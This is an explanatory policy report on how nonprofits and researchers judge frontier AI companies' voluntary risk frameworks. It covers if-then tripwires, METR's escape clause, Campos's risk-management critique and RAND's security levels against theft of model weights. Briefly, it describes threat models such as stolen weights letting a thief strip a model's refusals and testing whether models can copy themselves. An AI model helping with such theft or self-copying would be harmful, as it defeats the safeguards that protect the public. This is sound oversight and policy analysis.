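# Civil society standards for judging frontier AI companies' voluntary risk commitments

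## What companies promise and why outsiders set their own standards

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Since 2023 these companies have published voluntary commitments, which are promises not required by law, about severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In response, civil society organisations (nonprofits, think tanks, campaign groups and university centres) have published comparison standards, which describe what a company should do about risk so that anyone can judge its promises and actions. These standards are often more demanding than the companies' own commitments.

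### From the White House to Seoul

The first joint promises were voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the Biden administration announced in July 2023. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

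The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* sets out the companies' eight promises. Companies would red-team their models, meaning they would deliberately try to make them misbehave, and would test among other things whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself. They would guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated audio and images and publish reports on major new models. The remaining promises concerned information sharing, research on harms such as bias, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change. The text does not name a level of danger at which a company must stop. The promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's current best, and the companies intended all eight promises to last until regulation covered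 the same issues.

Within days, Morar and Trivedi (2023), policy analysts at the think tank New America, responded to the pledges in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. They welcomed the pledges but called them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They also noted that the text mentioned civil society only as a party that companies might choose to consult while developing safety standards. Morar and Trivedi wanted advocates and academics to help write those standards, and companies and civil society to agree on consequences for missing them.

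The British government then encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes it as the first document of its kind. OpenAI followed in December. At the summit, four large developers also made a checkable promise to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

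The next summit, in Seoul, went a good deal further on paper. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among them. Four more joined later. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks, before a further summit in France in early 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in an archive of AI governance documents. Under it a framework has to do the following:

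- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company mitigated it
- explain which mitigations will keep the risk below those thresholds
- lay down what the company will do if a model reaches one

The signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk low enough. The White House pledges had included no similar commitment.

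The Seoul text still leaves most of the judgement with the signatories. They choose the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and may carry on with a model if they themselves assess the remaining risk as acceptable. On outside scrutiny, they promise only to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so. The commitments still give outsiders some basis for judging companies because, according to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, said in the UK government release that he expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". In the same release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said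 that regulation would have to accompany it.

### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if they are not. Capability X is the tripwire. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper by Holden Karnofsky that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024, explains the idea using the example of a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, develop the idea in 2023.

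To turn that sentence into a working policy, a company starts with a threat model, which describes how its AI could lead to catastrophe, and identifies the capability this would require. It then needs evaluations to test how close a model is to that capability. Evaluators can't run the test with a real weapon, so they usually set an easier task, such as answering questions about biology, and infer that a model that fails it is far from managing the harder one. The main mitigations either stop users from getting dangerous help, for instance by training the model to refuse, or protect the model weights from theft, since a thief could remove the refusals. Finally, the company says what it will do if the tests show danger before the mitigations are ready, and a promise to stop at that point is called a pause commitment.

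Actual frameworks follow this plan unevenly. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the twelve frameworks that existed then and counts how many contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
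| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

These counts record whether each framework includes an element, without rating its quality, and some companies have rewritten their frameworks since. Still, every company reserved a way to change its policy, while a third gave no conditions for halting development. The bottom row matters more than it may seem, because a test that fails to draw out what a model can do will not show that the model has reached a tripwire.

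The wording of the thresholds varies too, even for the same danger. In the frameworks that METR quotes, Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is added expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources. None of these phrases contains a number, and it is hard to tell which company would have to act first. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that companies lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk and for linking capabilities to it, so their thresholds are often implicit.

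### Why a company's own promise is a weak yardstick

A company with a framework sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. If observers judge companies only by their own promises, one that promised little can score perfectly, while one that promised a lot and fell slightly short looks worse, even though the second company's models may be safer.

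The company can also change the standard it set for itself. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Many of the changes may well be improvements, and companies in a young field need room to revise. But Anthropic dropped important commitments in February 2026, a change Karnofsky defended in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter on the post objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can rewrite the condition at any time.

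In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that one of his and METR's original aims was to create "forcing functions". A company that had called a model unsafe without certain protections would hurry to build them, because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. On this view, the promise does not have to be ironclad, but people outside the company do have to notice whether it is kept. Embarrassment also puts little pressure on a company that lowers its standard before falling short of it, whereas a standard set by outsiders stays the same when the company revises its own.

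Commercial pressure is another reason to doubt companies' promises. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and concludes that regulation should eventually be stricter than the rules companies would choose for themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently.

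Companies, however, know their own systems, and the people who write a framework inside a company have to live with it, a constraint that outside authors don't face. In its comment on Anthropic's 2026 revision, GovAI judged that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company will not follow, though it also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse. Readers would learn very little about the differences between companies from a standard that none of them could meet.

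### Karnofsky's proposal

The idea of a deliberate outside yardstick takes up three sentences near the end of Karnofsky's 2024 paper. AI safety institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, could publish non-binding guidance on the if-then commitments that developers should adopt. Other civil society organisations could do the same. The guidance would be a check on the choices of for-profit companies, "a comparison point with more ambitious risk reduction measures" than companies had so far been willing to take on. (Karnofsky's wording puts the safety institutes within civil society. They are government bodies, and the term as used here leaves them out.)

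Karnofsky saw this as one step toward law. In his example timeline, more institutions, including civil society ones, publish if-then commitments over one to two years. Formal industry standards and outside audits follow, and then regulation based on whatever has proved practical. The proposal does not settle who should write or fund the guidance, or how to measure a company against it. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where he argued for the 2026 move from specific commitments to aspirational goals, as the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts.

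"More ambitious" also needs unpacking. A standard can ask for more than a company offers in at least three ways.

- It can set an earlier tripwire: the company will add safeguards once a model can coach a novice through building a weapon, and the standard requires them once tests suggest that the model is getting close.
- It can demand a stronger mitigation: the company protects its model weights against criminal groups, and the standard requires security that could resist a foreign intelligence service.
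- It can allow less discretion: the company will choose suitable safeguards when the time comes, and the standard names them in advance.

Companies had already moved some way along each of these lines by the time Karnofsky wrote. Anthropic's first policy included an early tripwire of a sort. The company planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would flag a model before it became dangerous. Google DeepMind's first framework, by contrast, gave the company very wide discretion to match safeguards to capabilities case by case.

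Standards written by outsiders are not always stricter than the companies' own. Karnofsky points to an escape clause suggested by METR, a civil society organisation, under which a company could continue past its own limit if rivals were building comparably dangerous models, provided that it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Such a clause is meant to address the risk that a company which stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Stricter standards can also have drawbacks, since an earlier tripwire will sometimes require expensive protection for a model that poses no serious danger. So it makes sense to ask how a standard is stricter, and what the drawbacks are, before calling it better.

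### Model commitments, ratings and trackers

Comparison standards take different forms to meet different needs. One form is the model commitment, a text that a company could adopt in whole or in part. It shows what a good promise would look like without judging any company. Organizations that draft such texts do not always recommend adopting them. METR, for example, labels its example frameworks as illustrative only.

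A rater applies criteria to evidence about a company and gives it a score or grade. To reach a total, the rater must decide, for example, how heavily to weigh a missing pause commitment against good security, and readers can dispute such decisions only if the rater publishes them.

A tracker is a running record of whether companies keep their promises. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes a simple one. A late 2025 version lists six organisations that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but still had not published a safety framework months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A list like this can show that a company broke a promise, but it can't show that the promise was too weak, because it judges companies only against their own commitments.

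It helps to know who funds any standard and who judges companies against it. Karnofsky thanks people at METR, the UK AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for discussions that informed his paper. Such discussions probably make a proposal more workable, but they also give readers reason to ask whether the companies' views of what is practical limited what it proposes.

Others can repeat a rating only if the criteria, the evidence and the reasons for each score are all public. The Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm from releasing it would outweigh the public benefit, and Bengio and colleagues cite findings that published evaluation reports leave out details and are hard to interpret. A rater who sees only public documents may end up grading how well a company describes its practices rather than the practices themselves.

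A company that improves its framework after a bad grade may have planned to do so anyway, so the order of events is weak evidence that the grade caused the change. Better evidence would be a statement from the company that it acted on the standard, or the standard's wording in the company's policy. At least one outside text has entered company policy in this way. By 2024, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had built security guidelines from the American research organisation RAND into their frameworks.

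## Model commitments and risk thresholds written outside the companies

### Karnofsky's worked commitment

Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment contains a complete if-then commitment that a company or a regulator could adopt. The tripwire is a model that can coach a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined actor would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Karnofsky expects that in practice a developer that can't meet these conditions would need to pause development once a model shows signs of approaching the tripwire.

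In the endnotes, the actor would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and a substantial chance is, for instance, more than 10 percent. Karnofsky gives no figure for "catastrophically damaging" but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for nearly the same danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates version 2 of the framework to 15 April 2025, and the December 2025 edition of the METR survey quotes its wording. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and the table compares High with Karnofsky's example.

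| Part of the commitment | Karnofsky's example | OpenAI's High level | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical threats | Karnofsky's is wider |
| Person helped | College education, no deep relevant expertise | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | OpenAI's is probably stricter |
| Time and money | Perhaps six months and $50,000 | Not stated | OpenAI's is vaguer |
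| Amount of help | A substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the person to create the threat | OpenAI's is vaguer |
| Point of comparison | None in the tripwire itself | Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI's is more exact |
| Severity | "Catastrophically damaging" | Any known biological or chemical threat | OpenAI's is broader; neither has a number |
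| Safeguards on use | A determined actor reliably fails to get the advice | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI's is vaguer |
| Security of weights | Theft by terrorists is highly unlikely | "Appropriate security controls" | OpenAI's is vaguer |
| If safeguards are missing | No deployment and no storage | No deployment; wider safeguards during development only at the Critical level | Karnofsky's is stricter |

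In the second row, OpenAI's threshold could trigger before Karnofsky's because a model needs less skill to help someone who already knows the basics. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 is also useful. If the company compared each new model with the AI already on the market, a dangerous model could seem to add little risk because other dangerous models already existed.

Karnofsky's version is better mainly for outsiders who want to check compliance. A red team can test whether determined people fail to get the advice, whereas only OpenAI decides when it has minimised a risk "sufficiently". But the 10 percent figure is an illustration, so a company could adopt the main text, choose 50 percent and still claim to follow it. The example is more exact than existing company policies but more ambitious only in places, and Karnofsky himself says it overlaps substantially with them.

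### Six candidate tripwires

Three months later Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, extended the approach to other dangers. Companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them, he observed, and phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" left a lot of room for interpretation. He did not blame the companies, since waiting for thorough research could have taken years. But he wanted public criteria for choosing a tripwire, and he proposed these:

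- The capability is part of a plausible account of how AI could cause harm.
- The necessary mitigations could be difficult. If they are quick and cheap, a company should just adopt them.
- Without them, there is a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
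- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion requires that the damage remain high after society has reacted. AI that is good at fraud may fail it because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. Ideally, Karnofsky adds, the expected damage prevented would outweigh the expense of the mitigations and the delays to beneficial uses of AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined catastrophic risk with examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Karnofsky's $10 billion figure would include smaller disasters if they were likely enough.

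His list has six capabilities. One is giving the weapons advice described in the earlier example, and another is helping a moderately resourced state get far more damaging chemical or biological weapons. Two concern cyberattacks: raising such a state's abilities to the level of the top intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The last two are dramatically lowering the cost of professional persuasion and automating, or dramatically accelerating, AI research.

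Karnofsky thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the cyber tripwires than for some of the others on his list, and he calls the gravest risks from automated AI research speculative and highly debatable. Companies also differ on what belongs on such a list. Of the twelve frameworks in the METR survey, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's name persuasion or manipulation among the risks they cover.

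Each tripwire comes with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For persuasion, experts would use AI to build the cheapest campaign they could, then randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or a traditional one and compare the cost per changed mind. A limit eval may be too expensive to run often, but developers can use it as a reference when designing cheaper tests. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test could offer reassurance, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

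This improves on thresholds that nobody knows how to test, but the choice of tripwires is harder to check. Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough damage estimates after talking to company teams, government institutes and subject experts. However, the paper gives only brief reasoning for each tripwire, and Karnofsky says it leaves significant possible objections unanswered. He had found much the same gap in the companies' frameworks.

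### METR's recommendations and the escape clause

Karnofsky's work grew out of proposals that METR had published a year earlier under its old name, ARC Evals. The group was then part of the Alignment Research Center, and METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It used the term "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, for what most companies now call a safety framework. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good one has five components, and METR offered sample language for each:

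- **Limits:** which observations about a model's capabilities would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe.
- **Protections:** which current safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch early warning signs promptly.
- **Response:** whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections can't improve quickly.
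- **Accountability:** how outsiders can verify compliance and criticise the policy, and how the developer will avoid rushed or opaque changes to it.

METR illustrates these components with demanding commitments. In one example, a developer that couldn't stop users from getting help with biological weapons would have to withhold the model from its own staff as well as its customers. In another, a developer with a model that could cause human extinction might commit to pausing indefinitely, until safety science had advanced enough.

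METR hoped such policies would appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought the fear premature, because a developer would stop only if tests found dangerous capabilities. It also saw them as practice for regulation. Developers would try the policies, third parties would compare and criticise them, and governments could later use the results. METR did not expect its components to be final, and thought outsiders would probably seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

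The same page contains METR's escape clause for competition. Before using it, a developer would have to believe that other companies' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and exhaust other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would also have to tell the authorities and its own staff that its scaling was no longer safe, accept accountability for the decision, and keep working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

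Karnofsky's summary of the idea in his Carnegie Endowment paper is much looser, although he refers readers to METR's wording for detail. In his version, a company may stop keeping its commitments if someone not bound by them is close to building more capable models. This doesn't require the rival to be dangerous, or the company to have tried anything else or to admit that its own models are unsafe. In a close race, that condition could hold most of the time. Companies have since found other ways to take rivals into account. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six companies whose frameworks consider how much risk their models add to that of competitors' models.

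### Campos's objection

In October 2023 Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety frameworks, attacked the whole approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023). He argued that risk management means showing that risks are below an acceptable level, so somebody must first define that level as a likelihood and a severity. He compared METR's components with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline for managing risk, and concluded that they lacked this step. METR's limits describe what a model can do, but not how likely harm is or how much of it is acceptable.

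A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose five people a year would try to use a model for an attack, each with a 9 percent chance of success. This is below Karnofsky's illustrative 10 percent, so his commitment would require nothing, yet the expected number of successful attacks is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 a year. Suppose also that society will accept at most one such attack in a hundred years, or 0.01 a year. If a model gave each attacker a 10 percent chance, safeguards would have to stop 98 percent of attempts, since 5 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.01. Setting an acceptable level of risk makes it possible to calculate how often attempts must be stopped to "reliably fail", which a tripwire alone does not.

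The obvious answer is that nobody knows how many people would try. A developer can at least test a capability and leave a safety margin below the tripwire. Karnofsky doubts that analysis of AI threats will ever be as rigorous as one would like. Campos replies that nuclear engineers in the 1970s estimated the probability of disasters that were also rare and poorly understood. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually required reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of one in 10,000 years. Campos says structured methods for collecting expert forecasts could produce similar estimates for AI.

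He informally asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual chance of extinction from one class of model in Anthropic's policy. Their answers included figures above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. These answers tell us little about the actual risk, and they show how far the AI field is from estimating it reliably. They do support his narrower point that a policy calling an outcome "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

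Campos also objected that the policies included no systematic search for risks, even though the worst nuclear accidents had surprised the engineers. He called METR's escape clause the "white knight clause", because every company believes that it is the responsible one and could race ahead to protect the world from the others. He thought the duty to inform the authorities would deter little if governments were so inactive that a company felt it had to step in. His criticism seems right about METR's wording too, because although the conditions are demanding, the company that wants to continue also judges whether it has met them.

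He did value METR's work on threat models and safety margins, and he conceded that many experts consider the ISO standards weak. He wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments", to say plainly that these commitments might be insufficient, and to point readers to rules that would be sufficient.

### The replies

METR changed its page on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that it presented these policies as a good substitute for regulation. In the revised text, METR says that voluntary commitments will not adequately contain the risks. Campos had asked for a similar change, but METR did not say whose feedback it had followed.

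Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts in a personal capacity, replied to Campos's post the same day. He agreed that current policies were insufficient but said the disagreement was about what would happen next. He thought that putting such policies into law would make stricter laws easier to pass later, and that AI's growing economic impact would keep creating opportunities to pass them. Campos expected dangerous systems to arrive before governments could correct a weak first version. Hubinger had already called good policies of this kind basically necessary as a first step in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023).

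Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of its proposal, made a similar argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He argued that even preliminary policies meaningfully reduce risk, because they make protective measures urgent and make a pause more likely if those measures are not in place. He agreed that such policies could not replace regulation.

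Later events give some support to each side. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted in the METR survey, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so part of the voluntary practice became law. But developers still choose their own thresholds and need only describe their approach to them, which is the kind of weak rule Campos feared. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. However, signatories may define the tiers by capability alone, and estimates of the risk itself are optional.

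Campos had also asked for evidence that companies would raise their ambitions over five years, as defenders of the first policies promised. Three years on, companies have revised their frameworks quickly, but Anthropic dropped commitments in February 2026, which is evidence against a steady rise in ambition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, is also unconvinced. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), it examined five company documents and judged that they fall short of the baseline for risk assessment in mature fields, where the worst case is far less severe than extinction and the thing being assessed can't subvert the test.

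### Recommending practice and describing it

METR's 2023 page recommends what companies should put in a policy, while *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what their policies contain. The two are easy to confuse because METR wrote both and the headings nearly match. For example, "response" on the 2023 page corresponds to the survey's conditions for halting deployment and development. But because the survey's list is drawn from company policies, it would omit anything important that every company left out.

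The survey can still serve as a rough check on the earlier recommendations. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have all nine elements. Amazon's lacks only conditions for halting development, which are also missing from the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and xAI. NVIDIA's framework has conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds to trigger them.

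The policies METR describes have also become less complete. Its first edition, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which had capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. By December 2025, five of the twelve policies covered lacked one or both. The three early policies came from companies that had volunteered before the Seoul summit, while many later ones came from companies meeting a deadline. A standard based on common practice would therefore have weakened as more companies adopted policies.

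METR has moved somewhat closer to ordinary risk management. Its *Safety Security Framework*, which links to the European code, has headings for estimating risk and for deciding whether to accept it. Campos had found both steps missing in 2023.

### Berkeley's intolerable risk thresholds

The Seoul commitments asked companies to explain how they chose their thresholds for intolerable risk and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. In February 2025, as the deadline arrived, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published guidance on setting thresholds, for governments as well as companies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) discusses which risks are in scope and how to estimate them, then sets out principles and recommends thresholds.

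Unlike a tripwire, a threshold for intolerable risk starts with an outcome that people should not have to accept. The developer then works back to the capabilities and safeguards that would keep the chance of that outcome low enough. In the made-up example above, the limit of one attack in a hundred years would come first, and the developer would derive the 98 percent from it. This method is only as reliable as its estimates, such as the number of attackers, so a developer would still need capability tests to know when a model was approaching the threshold.

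An AI company can reasonably claim to know best what its model can do, but it has no special knowledge of how much danger the public should tolerate. Campos held that no company should decide to increase catastrophic risk for society. Karnofsky also wanted input from the general public, arguing that deciding which potential catastrophes justify expensive precautions requires value judgements. This is a good reason for the Berkeley paper to address governments too, since the Seoul text gave companies' home governments only an advisory role in setting thresholds.

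### Closeness to the companies

Karnofsky had ties to companies his standard might bind. Before writing publicly, he privately encouraged them to adopt if-then commitments, as he notes in the Carnegie Endowment paper. At the end of his December 2024 paper, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He later joined Anthropic.

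It isn't clear whether these interests would favor stricter or looser standards. A strict standard could slow Anthropic down, but it could also suit a company that had already paid for strong safeguards and wanted its rivals to do the same. His later job doesn't show that the earlier papers were biased, but his lists are easier to trust where he gives reasons that others can check.

METR's proposal and the first company policy were probably developed together. METR wrote that it had been consulting with several parties, and it published its page on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. The survey describes that policy as a pilot of the concept METR had introduced. The good match between the two is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic would meet a standard it had no part in developing.

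This closeness may have helped METR's structure gain adoption while making it less ambitious. Companies adopted the structure widely, and no critic further from them has had comparable success. But the passages on biological weapons that the METR survey quotes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft give no budget, time limit or probability of success like those in Karnofsky's notes. They also don't state an acceptable likelihood of harm, as Campos demanded.

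Companies may accept whatever leaves them the most discretion, no matter who proposes it. That would explain this pattern more simply than groups giving up ambition in exchange for access, although both explanations fit. Karnofsky was as close to the companies as anyone, and his figures did not appear in those passages either. METR also recommended a demanding promise, to pause development, and most of the twelve companies included some version of it. The escape clause looks more like a concession to win adoption, because METR designed it for companies that feared losing a race.

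## RAND's security levels for protecting AI models

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a company could stop from stealing its models. The levels have influenced companies more directly than METR's recommendations, which shaped how companies lay out their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both referred to RAND's levels by name in their policies, and the European Union cites the report in its Code of Practice.

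### Why stolen weights defeat other safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that represent everything it has learned, according to *One Way to Make AI More Secure*, the RAND newsletter of 30 May 2024 that announced the report. Most frontier companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers use the models by sending requests. This lets a company filter what goes in and out, watch for misuse and close accounts.

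A thief who runs a copy of the model elsewhere avoids all of these safeguards and can also remove the model's refusals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites this loss of safeguards as the reason for protecting the weights. The company can't recall a stolen copy, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A company's promise that determined people won't get weapons advice from its model therefore depends on the security of the weights.

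Theft is also far cheaper than training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since weight files are very large and few people need to read them in full.

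### How RAND built the scale

RAND is a nonprofit but gets much of its funding from government, so it belongs to civil society only in the broad sense. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the report. Co-author Dan Lahav is chief executive of a security firm, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes, and such a firm could gain business if AI companies aimed for higher security levels.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and another four had worked at such companies. Six came from national security posts in government. RAND thanks Karnofsky for help with the report and Christiano for his insights, so some of the people who shaped if-then commitments also contributed to this standard.

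The team first sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill. It then listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each category. The experts often gave ranges or comments, so the published scores are RAND's interpretation of the central opinion. The team then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. For example, eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for everyone below the leading state-backed groups, so a company needs defences against them only at the top two levels. The team adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation.

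| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; indiscriminate mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups putting in moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state-level attackers in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
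| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations those states care about most |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The levels don't cover insider threats until SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. SL4 covers standard operations, of which the leading cyber-capable institutions can carry out more than 100 a year, while SL5 covers the few that they put their full resources behind.

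RAND gives each level a goal (the attacker to stop) and a benchmark (a list of measures that should stop that attacker). The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

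RAND does not say which models need which security level. In an if-then commitment, its scale can describe the mitigation, but a company or regulator has to choose the capability that triggers it. How strict the standard is in practice depends on the level they assign to that capability.

### Google DeepMind's mapping

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had several security levels. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* dates it to 17 May 2024. That was after RAND's 2023 interim report but shortly before its final report. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version that recommended a security level for each of its "critical capability levels", the company's term for tripwires. The company described the recommended security levels as the minimum that the whole frontier AI field should apply.

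Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, aligns its levels with RAND's and adds one of its own, SL2+.

| Tripwire capability | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people helped most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Helping with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
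| Manipulating people on a large scale | SL2+ | Harm spreads more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerating AI progress | SL3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones |
| Fully automating the work of AI research teams | SL4 | A thief could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities |

SL2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for states to RAND's SL2. RAND defines SL3 by largely the same attackers, yet Google DeepMind keeps SL3 as a separate, stricter step, so readers who know RAND's scale can't tell exactly where SL2+ falls on it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* treats SL2+ as a higher standard for misuse risks, and SL2+ does address RAND's warning about insiders at SL2.

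The reason given for the weapons threshold is also weak, because the person who steals a model need not be the one who uses it. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a novice could then download a copy. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the same entry that a leak could be highly damaging.

These levels are recommendations. When a model has reached one of the thresholds, the company will accept the risk if the weights have the recommended security or if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, which could mean that it matches the protection other companies give similar models. The company may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. For the most dangerous capability in the table, it says that the whole field must adopt SL4.

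The April 2026 update, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes in a note added to an earlier post, also introduced lower "tracked" capability levels so that the company would start managing some risks sooner. The update does not recommend a RAND level for them. In terms of the three kinds of ambition described earlier, the company has added earlier thresholds but kept its discretion over the security they require.

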